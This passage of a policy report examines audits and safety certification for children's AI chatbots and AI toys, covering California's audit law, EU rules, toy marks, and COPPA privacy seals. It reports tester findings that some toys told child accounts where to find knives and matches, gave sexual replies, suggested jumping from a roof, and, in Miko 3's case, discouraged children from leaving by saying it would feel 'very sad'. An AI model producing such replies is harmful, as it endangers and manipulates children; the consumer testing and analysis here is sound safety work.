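Most of the groups that wanted a stronger bill focused on how chatbots behave. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. The final law covers romantic interest and claims of a special relationship with the child, but not simulated friendship in general. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to stop companies from training models on children's conversations. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bill in April, but by July it offered its support in return for amendments that would bring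 the bill closer to a New York bill based on AB 1064. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, wanted protections for adults too. It also recommended replacing annual audits with audits every two years, which the final law requires.

Industry groups complained that much of the bill was too vague to audit. The law requires companies to assess harms including severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", but defines a child as anyone under 18. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that children's resilience varies widely with age, needs and support at home, and that auditing firms lack the expertise to judge such effects. The criticism is fair, but the legislature kept the wording. An auditor who can't define the harm may only check that the company has written its own definition. Legislators did replace a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies with one on flattery out of proportion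 to the context, but auditors must still judge what is out of proportion.

The Chamber said that companies had spent millions of dollars on similar European audits, partly because few auditors were qualified, but it didn't name the companies or itemize their costs. If an audit cost $4 million every two years, it would take 0.4% of annual revenue from a company at California's $500 million threshold, but 20% from one with $10 million. The exemption for companies below the threshold therefore deals with most of the objection from start-ups, whose trade group had called the cost disproportionate, though the shortage of auditors is harder to fix.

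TechNet argued that outside audits do not necessarily make products safer than thorough internal testing. That may be true of a company that tests honestly and acts on the results, but outsiders can't tell which companies do so without checking. Opponents had succeeded in removing the audit requirement from SB 243. They failed to remove it this time, but they got much of what they asked for in the final version: fewer audits, no rules from the Attorney General and no access for researchers.

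### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the European audits that the Chamber complained about. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their legal duties, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to children.

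The independence rules are stricter than California's in several ways. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited subjects in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterward. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. Large accounting firms do much of the auditing. EY, for example, audited both Google and Meta in the first round, published in late 2024.

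The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it won't. California's law requires neither an overall verdict nor a formal response.

| | SB 1119 in June 2026 | Adam's Law as enacted | Digital Services Act |
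|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every two years, and before some updates | Every year |
| Source of the rules for auditors | The Attorney General | AB 1405, with a separate route for accountants | The act itself and detailed rules from the European Commission |
| Who gets the full report | The company and the Attorney General | The company, and the Attorney General for cause | The platform, the Commission and a national regulator |
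| What the public gets | The Attorney General's annual report | The company's summary | The audit report, with redactions |

Platforms must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though they may remove confidential information. Google and Meta, which also make chatbots, already do this in Europe, so publication is practical for companies of the size that California's audits will cover at first.

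A published European report shows outsiders what the auditor examined, which duties the platform failed to meet and how it responded. It doesn't prove that the platform is safe for children, because European auditors also spend much of their effort on procedures. The Chamber also described European companies as stuck in a loop, with each audit starting as soon as the last one ends. California's two-year interval should ease that problem, and publishing the reports would add little work.

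## AI toys and the marks they already carry

A chatbot on a website usually carries no safety mark. If a company puts the same chatbot inside a teddy bear, toy law in Britain and the European Union requires one. The mark means that the maker has declared that the bear meets safety rules about choking, fire and poisonous paint. In practice, a maker can put the mark on the bear without anyone having checked what the bear says to a child.

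### What the mark on a British toy covers

Great Britain accepts either its own UKCA mark or the CE mark on toys, and both cover the same hazards. The UK government's guide for businesses, *Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011* (2025), lists physical and mechanical dangers, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. The rules name specific allergenic fragrances that a toy must not contain. The only aspect of a toy's voice they regulate is its volume, because loud toys can damage hearing.

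Most toy makers can declare compliance themselves, as with CE marking in general, and they must keep the paperwork for ten years. A maker needs an outside assessor, called an approved body in Britain, if official standards don't cover all the relevant safety requirements or if the maker doesn't follow those standards. The assessor examines the design and the evidence, and must refuse a certificate if the toy doesn't meet the requirements.

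The law also has a much broader rule that a toy must not endanger health or safety when children use it in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". A toy bear that encourages an eight-year-old to jump off a roof arguably breaks this rule. If so, its maker shouldn't be able to rely on self-declaration, because no official toy standard covers conversation. But an approved body would have no agreed test to run. A maker that regards speech as outside toy safety can also follow the standards on small parts and batteries, sign the declaration and start selling.

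Local trading standards officers enforce the rules. They can have a dangerous toy withdrawn or recalled, and offenders in England and Wales face unlimited fines or up to six months in prison. The authorities can therefore already act against a talking toy, provided they can show that its words put children at risk.

### America's compulsory laboratory tests

American law is stricter about who does the testing, but it doesn't cover what a toy says either. In 2007, companies including Mattel recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which made the main voluntary toy standard compulsory. It also stopped makers of children's products from certifying them without third-party testing.

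A company must send samples of any product intended mainly for children aged 12 or under to a laboratory accepted by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The laboratory, which must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, checks the product against each rule that applies, such as the lead limits of 100 parts per million overall and 90 in paint. The maker or importer then issues a certificate based on the results, and must have the product retested at regular intervals and after any change that could affect compliance.

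The maker still chooses and pays the laboratory, but Congress set extra conditions for laboratories in which a manufacturer owns 10% or more. The CPSC can accept such a laboratory only if it finds that the laboratory would protect children at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must shield its results from the owner's influence, and staff must be able to report pressure to the CPSC confidentially. Mattel later won approval for several of its own laboratories under these "firewall" rules.

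Compulsory testing hasn't kept every poisonous toy out of the country. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) counted 498 violation notices that the CPSC issued for toys in the first half of 2025. Of the shipments involved, 65 exceeded the overall lead limit and 11 had too much lead in their paint. These violations show that a law requiring tests also needs inspectors to catch companies that ignore it, although the figures don't show what share of all toys broke the rules.

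Under the retesting rule, the maker of an AI toy may have to pay for another laboratory test if it switches to a new paint supplier. Replacing the language model that produces every sentence the toy speaks doesn't require a new test, because none of the compulsory toy tests covers speech.

Some sellers also blur the age limits that toy law depends on. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, many of them promoted for children as young as three but listed with an age setting of 16 to 18. An age label alone doesn't exempt a toy from American testing law, because the CPSC also considers how the seller advertises it, but the seller can cite the label to argue that the law doesn't apply.

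### What testers heard

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group that has reported on toy safety for 40 years, first tested AI toys for its 2025 report. Murray and colleagues bought four, but one couldn't hold an internet connection. They asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

The Kumma teddy bear, made by the Chinese company FoloToy, did worst. It described where to find knives, pills and matches. In long conversations it discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up sexual topics the researchers hadn't mentioned. The researchers think a child is unlikely to ask the questions they asked, but the bear's tendency to escalate sexual conversations is a fault however they start.

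Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could switch to another model on a website. The bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when it used a model made by the French company Mistral. To certify the bear as sold, an assessor would have to test it with every model the owner could choose.

The other two toys refused to answer most questions about dangerous objects. However, Miko 3, a small robot for ages five to ten, told the researchers where to find matches and plastic bags when they set the user's age to five. It also discouraged them from leaving, once telling a researcher that it would feel "very sad". Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it duller but also harder to steer gradually toward inappropriate answers.

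Common Sense Media also tested Miko 3, along with two soft toys, Grem and Bondu, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) judged 27% of the toys' replies inappropriate for children and rated AI toys Unacceptable. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old asked for more places to jump from, Miko 3 suggested "your roof, or a window". Bondu alerted parents to a series of statements about self-harm, but not to a later exchange in which it gave guidance on hazardous household chemicals.

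The 27% figure is too high to be the failure rate in ordinary play. At that rate, a parent who listened to 20 independent replies would have a 99.8% chance of hearing an inappropriate one. Yet in a Common Sense Media poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% weren't sure. Common Sense Media takes this gap as a sign that the real rate is much higher than parents report. Parents surely miss a lot, but the gap also exists because the testers asked about risky subjects on purpose.

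In November 2026, PIRG published tests of seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. The Alilo toy is marketed for children as young as three. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Seven toys are too small a sample to tell us much about the whole market. Even if PIRG had picked them at random, the true share of failing toys could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

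The repeat tests are more revealing, because they show which makers had fixed their toys.

| Toy | Earlier findings | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear (FoloToy) | Explicit sexual conversations; where to find knives and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Sexually explicit answers | Sexually explicit answers again; where to find bleach and knives |
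| Miko 3 robot (Miko) | Discouraged users from leaving; suggested jumping from a roof | Protested less when users left; parents could turn off the chatbot |

After the earlier tests, FoloToy suspended sales of Kumma for what it called a "comprehensive internal safety audit" and said that PIRG might have tested an older version, according to GB News' *Children taught about kinks, BDSM and where to find knives*. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review". Only one of the toys passed the next test, and parents couldn't have predicted that from the two companies' statements, which is a good argument against basing a mark on a maker's own audit.

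### Britain's 28 toys

*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, Byline Times, 6 November 2026) reports that British campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. The count comes from campaigners, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody tested the toys. But parents can't tell an untested toy from one whose maker keeps its results private.

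One of the 28 was a plush bunny sold under the name Luocute for children aged three and up. Its maker advertised conversation in 66 languages and a feature that copies a parent's voice. An adult from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children spoke to it as a young child would, and the bunny gave sexual replies, including one suggesting that a child could consent to sexual touching. Amazon removed it after Byline Times asked about it. Another campaign group, Set@16, says it was back on sale about 48 hours later.

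*UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a letter in which 52 MPs and peers ask the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to use his existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proved safe. Campaigners delivered the letter to Downing Street on 20 November. The government told Byline Times that it was "urgently investigating" the bunny.

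The second article's headline is about a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. This is a weaker finding than Miko 3's answer about the roof, because the tester supplied the dangerous idea. But it suggests that a safety test should check whether an older sibling or a stranger could use the toy to pass on a harmful message.

### Shops act as gatekeepers

On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed the toys to be safe. Verghese (2026) announced the request in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* for the American campaign group Fairplay.

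Ten days later, news broke that Amazon had removed many of the toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares the new screening to the kind Amazon might normally apply to fire extinguishers and life jackets.

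According to Fairplay, Amazon removed toys from eight brands. The brands include Alilo and GoLabs, whose toys gave sexually explicit answers in PIRG's latest tests, but also Miko, whose robot had improved. Fairplay complained that Amazon had missed some AI toys and that it was unclear how the approval process would work.

This process could affect makers more than any voluntary mark, because a toy company that can do without a logo may still fail if it can't sell on Amazon. But the process lacks most of what makes certification credible. Amazon hasn't published what standard a toy must meet, who tests it or how many failures are acceptable, and it earns money from the toys it approves. Amazon could solve much of this by publishing its requirements and accepting results only from accredited laboratories, as the CPSC does for lead.

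Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys marketed to children if they don't meet its certification requirements. eBay said it continually reviews its policies and works with regulators, but according to Fairplay, it hadn't followed Amazon by early December.

Two American states are banning some AI chatbot toys rather than waiting for a safety test. California's four-year ban on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban on certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under starts on 22 February. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both the California ban and the chatbot audit law, said the pause would allow time to get protections right.

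### A privacy seal on a toy that failed

At least one toy that gave dangerous advice to a child's account comes from a company that advertises a children's privacy seal. Miko described its product to Giella as "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified" but gave no date for the certification, so its statement doesn't show whether Miko 3 held the seal when the toy gave Common Sense Media the answer about the roof.

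Even if it did, the robot's answer wouldn't have breached the law named in the seal. COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, is an American law on how online services handle personal data from children under 13. A company must explain what it collects, get a parent's permission, keep the data secure and let parents delete it. The law doesn't cover what a toy says, so a toy that recommended a window to jump from could still comply.

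Following COPPA doesn't guarantee a low privacy risk either. Common Sense Media rated AI toys High risk on data, because they record children at home and some share the recordings with other companies. Privacy seals have a mixed record even on privacy.

Miko also said that its robot beats leading general-purpose AI models in its internal safety tests, and that PIRG had found its safeguards the most consistent in the 2026 report. Beating general-purpose models is a low standard for a toy aimed at five-year-olds, since OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. In March 2026, a group of US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, to act against companies that deceptively sell AI toys as "safe" or "academic" (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026).

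### What parents told BSI

BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports a FocalData survey of 1,000 UK parents with children aged up to 16. In the survey, 91% said that "a recognised safety certification or mark for AI toys" would be important, including 29% who called it essential.

With 1,000 parents surveyed, random error is only about two percentage points. The question itself is a bigger problem, because few parents would tell a pollster that a safety mark for toys is unimportant, especially when saying yes doesn't commit them to paying for one. The 29% who chose "essential" are probably a better guide to strong demand. BSI's announcement doesn't give the full wording of the questions or show how much more parents would pay for a marked toy. BSI also sells certification, so it benefits from evidence that parents want more of it.

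The headline claim that half of children have AI toys also needs care, because the question covered any "AI enabled toy or learning device". BSI gives tablets as an example, so many of these families may not own a toy that talks.

BSI also says no widely recognised framework yet covers an AI toy's behaviour or its effects on a child's development. In the same survey, 78% of parents worried that a device might answer sensitive questions in ways they couldn't oversee.

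### New rules in Europe, and Britain's plans

The European Union has decided to widen what its toy mark covers. Its new Toy Safety Regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030. Makers of digital toys will then have to consider risks to children's mental health, where relevant, in their safety assessments. Each toy will also need a digital product passport, an online record that shoppers and customs officers can open by scanning a code.

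This brings a talking toy's behaviour within toy law, but there is still no standard for testing conversation. Without one, a maker could consider the risk to mental health, judge it low, and record that in its file. A four-year-old who gets an AI bear at Christmas 2026 will be seven or eight by the time the rules apply.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* says that the Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children, which is a common example of what it prohibits, but the legal test is narrower. A toy built to pressure children into dangerous stunts would clearly be banned, but a toy that gave one careless answer might not be, because a regulator would have to show that it exploited the child's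 age.

The EU AI Act's stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, keep logs, and ensure accuracy and human oversight. AI in a toy is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if toy law requires a third party to assess the toy. The second condition could leave a large gap, because a maker that can declare for itself that a toy bear meets the standards for physical hazards can argue that the chatbot inside isn't high-risk. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

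Britain's plans are less definite. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new product safety rules without another act of Parliament. According to BSI, the government says in its proposed product safety framework that the rules should address harm linked to AI, including in toys. A parliamentary committee is also launching an inquiry into how digital devices affect children's cognitive development.

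In the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, George Looker, who runs the early-years charity Babyzone, wants companies to market generative AI toys to parents only where there is robust evidence and clear regulation. That would require more than a new label.

Northern Ireland may get new rules before the rest of the UK because it follows EU law on toys. From August 2030, the maker of a talking bear sold there will probably have to consider the child's mental health. Whether the same requirement applies in Great Britain will depend on what ministers decide.

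## How children's privacy seals have performed

The privacy seal that Miko advertises belongs to an American system that has certified children's websites, apps and toys since about 2000. No other voluntary scheme for children's digital products has such a long record. Researchers comparing certified sites and apps with uncertified ones have often found that the certified ones did no better.

### Shelter in return for a yearly review

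Congress set up the system in 1998 as part of COPPA, the children's privacy law. An industry group or company writes privacy guidelines and asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve them. Under the current rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, the guidelines must protect children at least about as well as the law does. The approved programme, called a safe harbor, must review each member's privacy and security practices at least once a year and discipline members that break the guidelines. Six programmes were operating in 2025, when FTC staff estimated that the law applied to about 6,140 companies.

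kidSAFE, whose seal Miko advertises, lists the steps for earning it. The maker pays for membership, kidSAFE audits the product, and the maker fixes any gaps with kidSAFE's guidance. The maker can then post the seal, and the process repeats every year. Members also get continuing advice on compliance, which ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid if kidSAFE were certifying their AI management systems.

Membership also gives companies some protection from enforcement. The FTC treats a company that follows approved guidelines as complying with most of the COPPA rule, and considers its record in the programme before taking action. *Companies Settle with New York to Stop Tracking Children Online* (Chang, 2016) reported that settlements with New York's attorney general included penalties of $500,000 for Viacom, $250,000 for Mattel and $85,000 for JumpStart. Hasbro paid nothing because it belonged to a safe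 harbor, although it had failed to disclose some of the tracking on its children's pages, according to Winston & Strawn's *New York AG Concludes Operation Child Tracker*.

Companies that collect a lot of children's data and have reason to fear an investigation have much more to gain from this protection than careful companies that collect almost no data.

### When the wrong companies apply

Adverse selection, which is related to the lemons problem, occurs when the people who choose to take part in something are worse risks than those who stay out. Bad drivers, for instance, may want more car insurance than good ones. In the same way, a seal can mislead consumers if the companies that seek it are less trustworthy than those that don't.

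Suppose there are 100 children's products, of which 40 are safe. Makers of safe products see little need for a seal, so only 30% of them (12) apply, compared with 60% of the makers of unsafe products (36). The certifier passes all the safe applicants but also 70% of the unsafe ones, or about 25. Only 32% of the 37 certified products are then safe, compared with 45% of the 63 uncertified ones, so a parent would be more likely to get a safe product by avoiding the seal than by looking for it.

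The certifier in this example rejects more than a fifth of its applicants, and every product it rejects is unsafe. The seal still misleads, because 60% of unsafe products apply and 70% of those pass, so 42% of all unsafe products carry it, compared with 30% of safe ones. The seal would indicate safety only if safe products were more likely to carry it than unsafe ones. At these application rates, the certifier would have to pass fewer than half of the unsafe applicants.

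| Who applies | Unsafe applicants that pass | Certified products that are safe | Uncertified products that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of safe makers, 60% of unsafe | 70% | 32% | 45% |
| 30% of safe makers, 60% of unsafe | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% of safe makers, 60% of unsafe | 10% | 77% | 33% |
| Everyone, by law | 70% | 49% | 0% |
| Everyone, by law | 10% | 87% | 0% |

A stricter test reverses the result even if participation stays voluntary. Mandatory certification also reverses it, because makers of safe products can no longer stay out, but it doesn't fix a weak test. If every maker had to apply and the certifier still passed 70% of unsafe products, just over half of the certified products would be unsafe. A regulator could at least identify the products that failed and take them off the market.

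### Edelman's test of TRUSTe

TRUSTe ran the best-known privacy seal for websites in general, along with a COPPA safe harbor. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the general seal disproportionately attracted untrustworthy sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, which checked websites automatically and had Edelman on its advisory board. Its software entered a different email address in every sign-up form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

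Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were rated untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without it. TRUSTe had certified about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman controlled for popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

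TRUSTe's membership also got worse as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed the later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman had no record of sites' past behavior and assumed it matched their behavior when tested, so the trend suggests that TRUSTe recruited worse sites, not that its old members deteriorated. Edelman argues that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that dubious sites could benefit from it until users noticed the change.

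TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But the certifier in the worked example refuses nearly twice as many applicants, and its seal is still misleading. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many bad applicants were certified.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's seal did not cover. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so some of the failures reflect the seal's narrow scope rather than careless checking. Edelman replies that users take such a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Enforcement also seemed weak. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none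 required a member to change anything.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 sites failed. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a result that good would occur by chance about 7% of the time if its members were no better than other sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's members did worse than other sites, though that could also be chance. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

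### What certified children's apps did

Edelman studied websites for the general public. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested children's apps against COPPA. It covered 5,855 popular free Android apps whose developers had promised Google that they complied with the law. Each app ran for ten minutes on a phone while software tapped and swiped at random. A modified version of Android recorded what personal data the app accessed, and a network monitor recorded what it sent and to whom.

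COPPA generally requires a parent's consent, which no parent had given if random taps could set off a transmission. The researchers therefore judged that roughly 57% of the apps were potentially breaking the law.

The researchers then looked for apps certified by a safe harbor programme. Only two of the seven programmes published a list, so the researchers searched for seals and for mentions in privacy policies, and found 237 certified apps.

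| Safe harbor | Certified apps tested | Apps that sent location or contact details |
|---|---|---|
| CARU (Children's Advertising Review Unit) | 66 | 1 (1.5%) |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 (12.3%) |
| ESRB (Entertainment Software Rating Board) | 43 | 1 (2.3%) |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) |
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 (41.7%) |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 (25.0%) |
| Aristotle | 1 | 0 |
| All certified apps | 237 | 24 (10.1%) |

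Of all 5,855 apps, 4.8% sent location or contact details without consent, and the rate among certified apps was more than twice as high. Certified apps were also more likely to send identifying codes to advertising and analytics companies whose terms forbid their use in children's apps (33% against 19%). On other measures, such as sending GPS coordinates, the two groups were almost the same.

Rates differed widely between programmes. Without TRUSTe, the rate for certified apps falls to 6.6%, which is not clearly different from the rate for all apps. CARU and ESRB together had two offending apps out of 109, a lower rate than average, but the numbers are small enough that this could be chance. TRUSTe's 24 apps came from only seven companies, so one careless developer could account for several of its ten offending apps.

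Apps that collect data have the most reason to seek a COPPA seal, so the study doesn't show that certification made apps worse. Some of them might have behaved worse without a review. To measure the review's effect, researchers would have to test the same apps before and after it. Some transmissions may also have been legal under exemptions that the software couldn't recognise. But the true number of violations may be higher, because random tapping missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found in an earlier trial. Even so, a parent choosing between two apps could not have taken the seal as a sign of better privacy.

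The researchers suspect that many developers broke the rules by accident. Developers build apps with ready-made code from other companies, and may not know what that code sends or who receives it. A developer could therefore answer a certifier's questions honestly and still be wrong. By 2018, testing the apps themselves was a quick way to catch such errors. With eight phones, the researchers could test about 1,000 apps a day, so testing all 237 certified apps would have taken them about six hours.

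### Skipped reviews and a programme that quit

Regulators found that some programmes had not done the checks they promised. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which it accused of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013 while telling the public that it reviewed every seal holder each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The FTC (2015) also ordered it to keep comprehensive records of its COPPA work for ten years.

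TRUSTe said that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*. Its chief executive said that the affected clients had multi-year agreements and that TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every two years. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reported that most of the missed reviews did not involve COPPA.

Campaigners called the payment, which works out at less than $200 per missed review, too small to deter anyone. The FTC replied that it was "a significant portion" of what clients had paid TRUSTe for the missing reviews. That somewhat undermines the FTC's defence, because if the payment was only a portion of the fees, TRUSTe kept the rest. Apart from legal costs and a damaged reputation, a certifier could be caught and still keep money for reviews it never did.

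In 2017, New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of its 32 COPPA customers for other companies' tracking software (Hunton Privacy Blog, *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement*, 2017). The attorney general also alleged that TRUSTe had certified some sites despite having information that trackers there were using children's data illegally. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to review each customer every year, which the federal rule already required.

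The FTC took two decades to remove a programme from its approved list. In early 2021 it warned Aristotle, which it had approved in 2012, that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle's answer was inadequate, and FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, before the commissioners could vote. Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the bodies that police them.

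A company may keep claiming a seal after the programme expels it. According to the campaign group Public Knowledge (2024), CARU ended the games company Miniclip's membership in 2015, but Miniclip kept claiming to be a member until mid-2019.

### The programmes' defence

The remaining programmes argue that their rivals' failures shouldn't count against them. PRIVO welcomed Aristotle's removal under the heading "Not All Safe Harbors are Equal", and the app results support that claim, although PRIVO's own apps did worse than average. CARU told the FTC that it charges companies only for the review and doesn't require them to buy anything else. According to its parent organisation, BBB National Programs, CARU evaluates what data a product collects, looks for tracking and reads the company's documents before granting a seal. Programmes also say they catch problems that a regulator overseeing thousands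 of companies would never reach, which is plausible because a yearly review by a competent assessor is better than no review.

But these arguments are about effort, and outsiders need results to judge a seal program. CARU may well be much better than TRUSTe was, although a parent in 2018 could not have known that from the seals.

### What the 2025 rules make public

The FTC tightened its supervision of the programmes in 2025, and they now have to publish a list of every website and service they certify and update it every six months. If a certificate covers a game on one operating system but not another, the list must show that. A parent could now check a claim like Miniclip's by looking for the game on CARU's list.

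Most of the new information goes only to the FTC. Each year, a programme must name the members that have left, describe its business model and any extra services it sells, and send copies of complaints about members that broke its guidelines. It must also summarise its assessments and describe each disciplinary action. From 2028, it must report every three years on the technology it uses to assess members. ESRB worried that it would have to disclose every small correction, and the FTC agreed that programmes need not report faults that members fixed without formal discipline.

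One commenter wanted programmes to publish the assessments themselves, so that parents could compare programmes and companies would have a reason to join the strictest. The FTC refused in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), because assessments can contain confidential information and because assessors might stop recording faults if the assessments were public. The second reason is serious. Neither reason prevents a programme from publishing how many applicants it refused and how many members it expelled, but the rule doesn't require that either. A product that loses its certificate disappears from the list, much as in BSI's directory.

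The FTC also asked about conflicts of interest. Commenters pointed out that programmes benefit from having more members and may sell advice to the companies they assess. ESRB denied that a conflict was inherent and cited the FTC's "robust" oversight. The FTC decided that the new reports would be enough and added no rules on who pays or on consulting.

### Seals now on sale for AI products

Several of these programmes now certify AI products or sell seals to their makers. kidSAFE offers at least three seals for chatbots and AI toys, and ESRB's seal is open to digital products generally.

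| Seal | What happens before the maker displays it | What the public can look up |
|---|---|---|
| kidSAFE AI DEVELOPER | The maker pays for membership | A directory of members |
| kidSAFE SAFE CERTIFIED | kidSAFE carries out an online safety audit | A directory of members |
| kidSAFE+ COPPA CERTIFIED | kidSAFE audits compliance with the privacy law, and the maker fixes any gaps | A directory of members |
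| ESRB Privacy Certified Kids Seal | ESRB assesses the product's privacy policies and practices | A list of certified products |

The AI DEVELOPER seal is the most worrying. According to kidSAFE, it demonstrates a developer's "commitment to designing safe, ethical, and age-appropriate AI features". The maker pays, receives the seal and posts it, and only then attends educational seminars. It must also deal with any safety complaints from consumers. The maker needs no other kidSAFE seal, and the listed steps include no test of the product, so nothing in the process keeps an unsafe product out. If makers applied at the rates in the worked example and all of them passed, 25% of the products with the seal would be safe, compared with 54% of those without it. Nobody has measured who buys this seal, so the real figures could be better.

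The COPPA seal involves a real audit, but only of privacy. Buddy.ai, whose AI tutor teaches children English, announced its certification in *Buddy.ai, the Leading Conversational AI Tutor for Kids*, telling the parents of its 20 million annual users that they could "rest assured" that the tutor was "a safe and privacy-friendly choice". The certificate supports only the privacy claim. kidSAFE itself has warned that its seals are not ratings of the quality or age-appropriateness of a product's language or other content, although it considers content in its reviews.

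These programmes may struggle to review even information security. When the FTC proposed that they review members' security as well as their privacy, kidSAFE objected that this would exceed the programmes' competence and force them to raise their fees, but the FTC went ahead with the proposal.

kidSAFE's sales pages for its AI DEVELOPER and COPPA seals give no figures for refusals or withdrawals. Its directory shows each product's publisher and the year it joined. ESRB's *Kids Seal Certified Products* lists only products that ESRB has certified, so it doesn't show how many failed. Both programmes must tell the FTC which members have left their COPPA seals. The AI DEVELOPER seal doesn't certify compliance with COPPA, so a maker could give it up or lose it without the FTC hearing about it.

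## What parents take a mark to mean

Parents can draw the wrong conclusion from a mark even if the certifier tests AI tutors properly, fails the bad ones and keeps its register up to date. They may assume the mark covers dangers nobody tested for, take a minimum standard as proof of safety, watch their child less closely, or decide that a tutor without the mark must be dangerous. Researchers have decent evidence on some of these mistakes and almost none on others. The evidence on how parents see products without a mark mostly points the opposite way.

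### Assuming the mark covers everything

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the UK's product safety regulator, surveyed 2,530 adults in mid-2023 to test whether they knew what common marks mean. It asked them to choose the closest definition of each mark (OPSS, 2024).

| Mark | Correct meaning | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Age warning on toys | Not suitable for children under a stated age | 56% |
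| Lion Mark | A toy that an industry association considers safe and high quality | 24% |
| CE | Conforms to European health, safety and environmental standards | 23% |
| BSI Kitemark | Tested and checked against a recognised industry standard | 20% |
| UKCA | Conforms to UK health, safety and environmental standards | 19% |

People with children at home did no better than others on questions about the two toy marks. But 40% said they didn't know what CE meant, and 56% said the same of UKCA. Those people don't necessarily expect too much of the marks, so the survey is better evidence of ignorance than of overconfidence.

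Tests with fake marks give more direct evidence that some people trust a logo with little reason. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) describes a survey that mixed three real privacy seals with a fake made from clip art. In that survey, 15% of consumers recognised the fake as legitimate, compared with 42% for TRUSTe and 8% for WebTrust, both of which were real. Ireland's standards body, NSAI, showed 984 people a genuine CE mark beside a fake, and 49% did not recognise the genuine one. If respondents had to choose one of the two, that is about the result guessing would produce.

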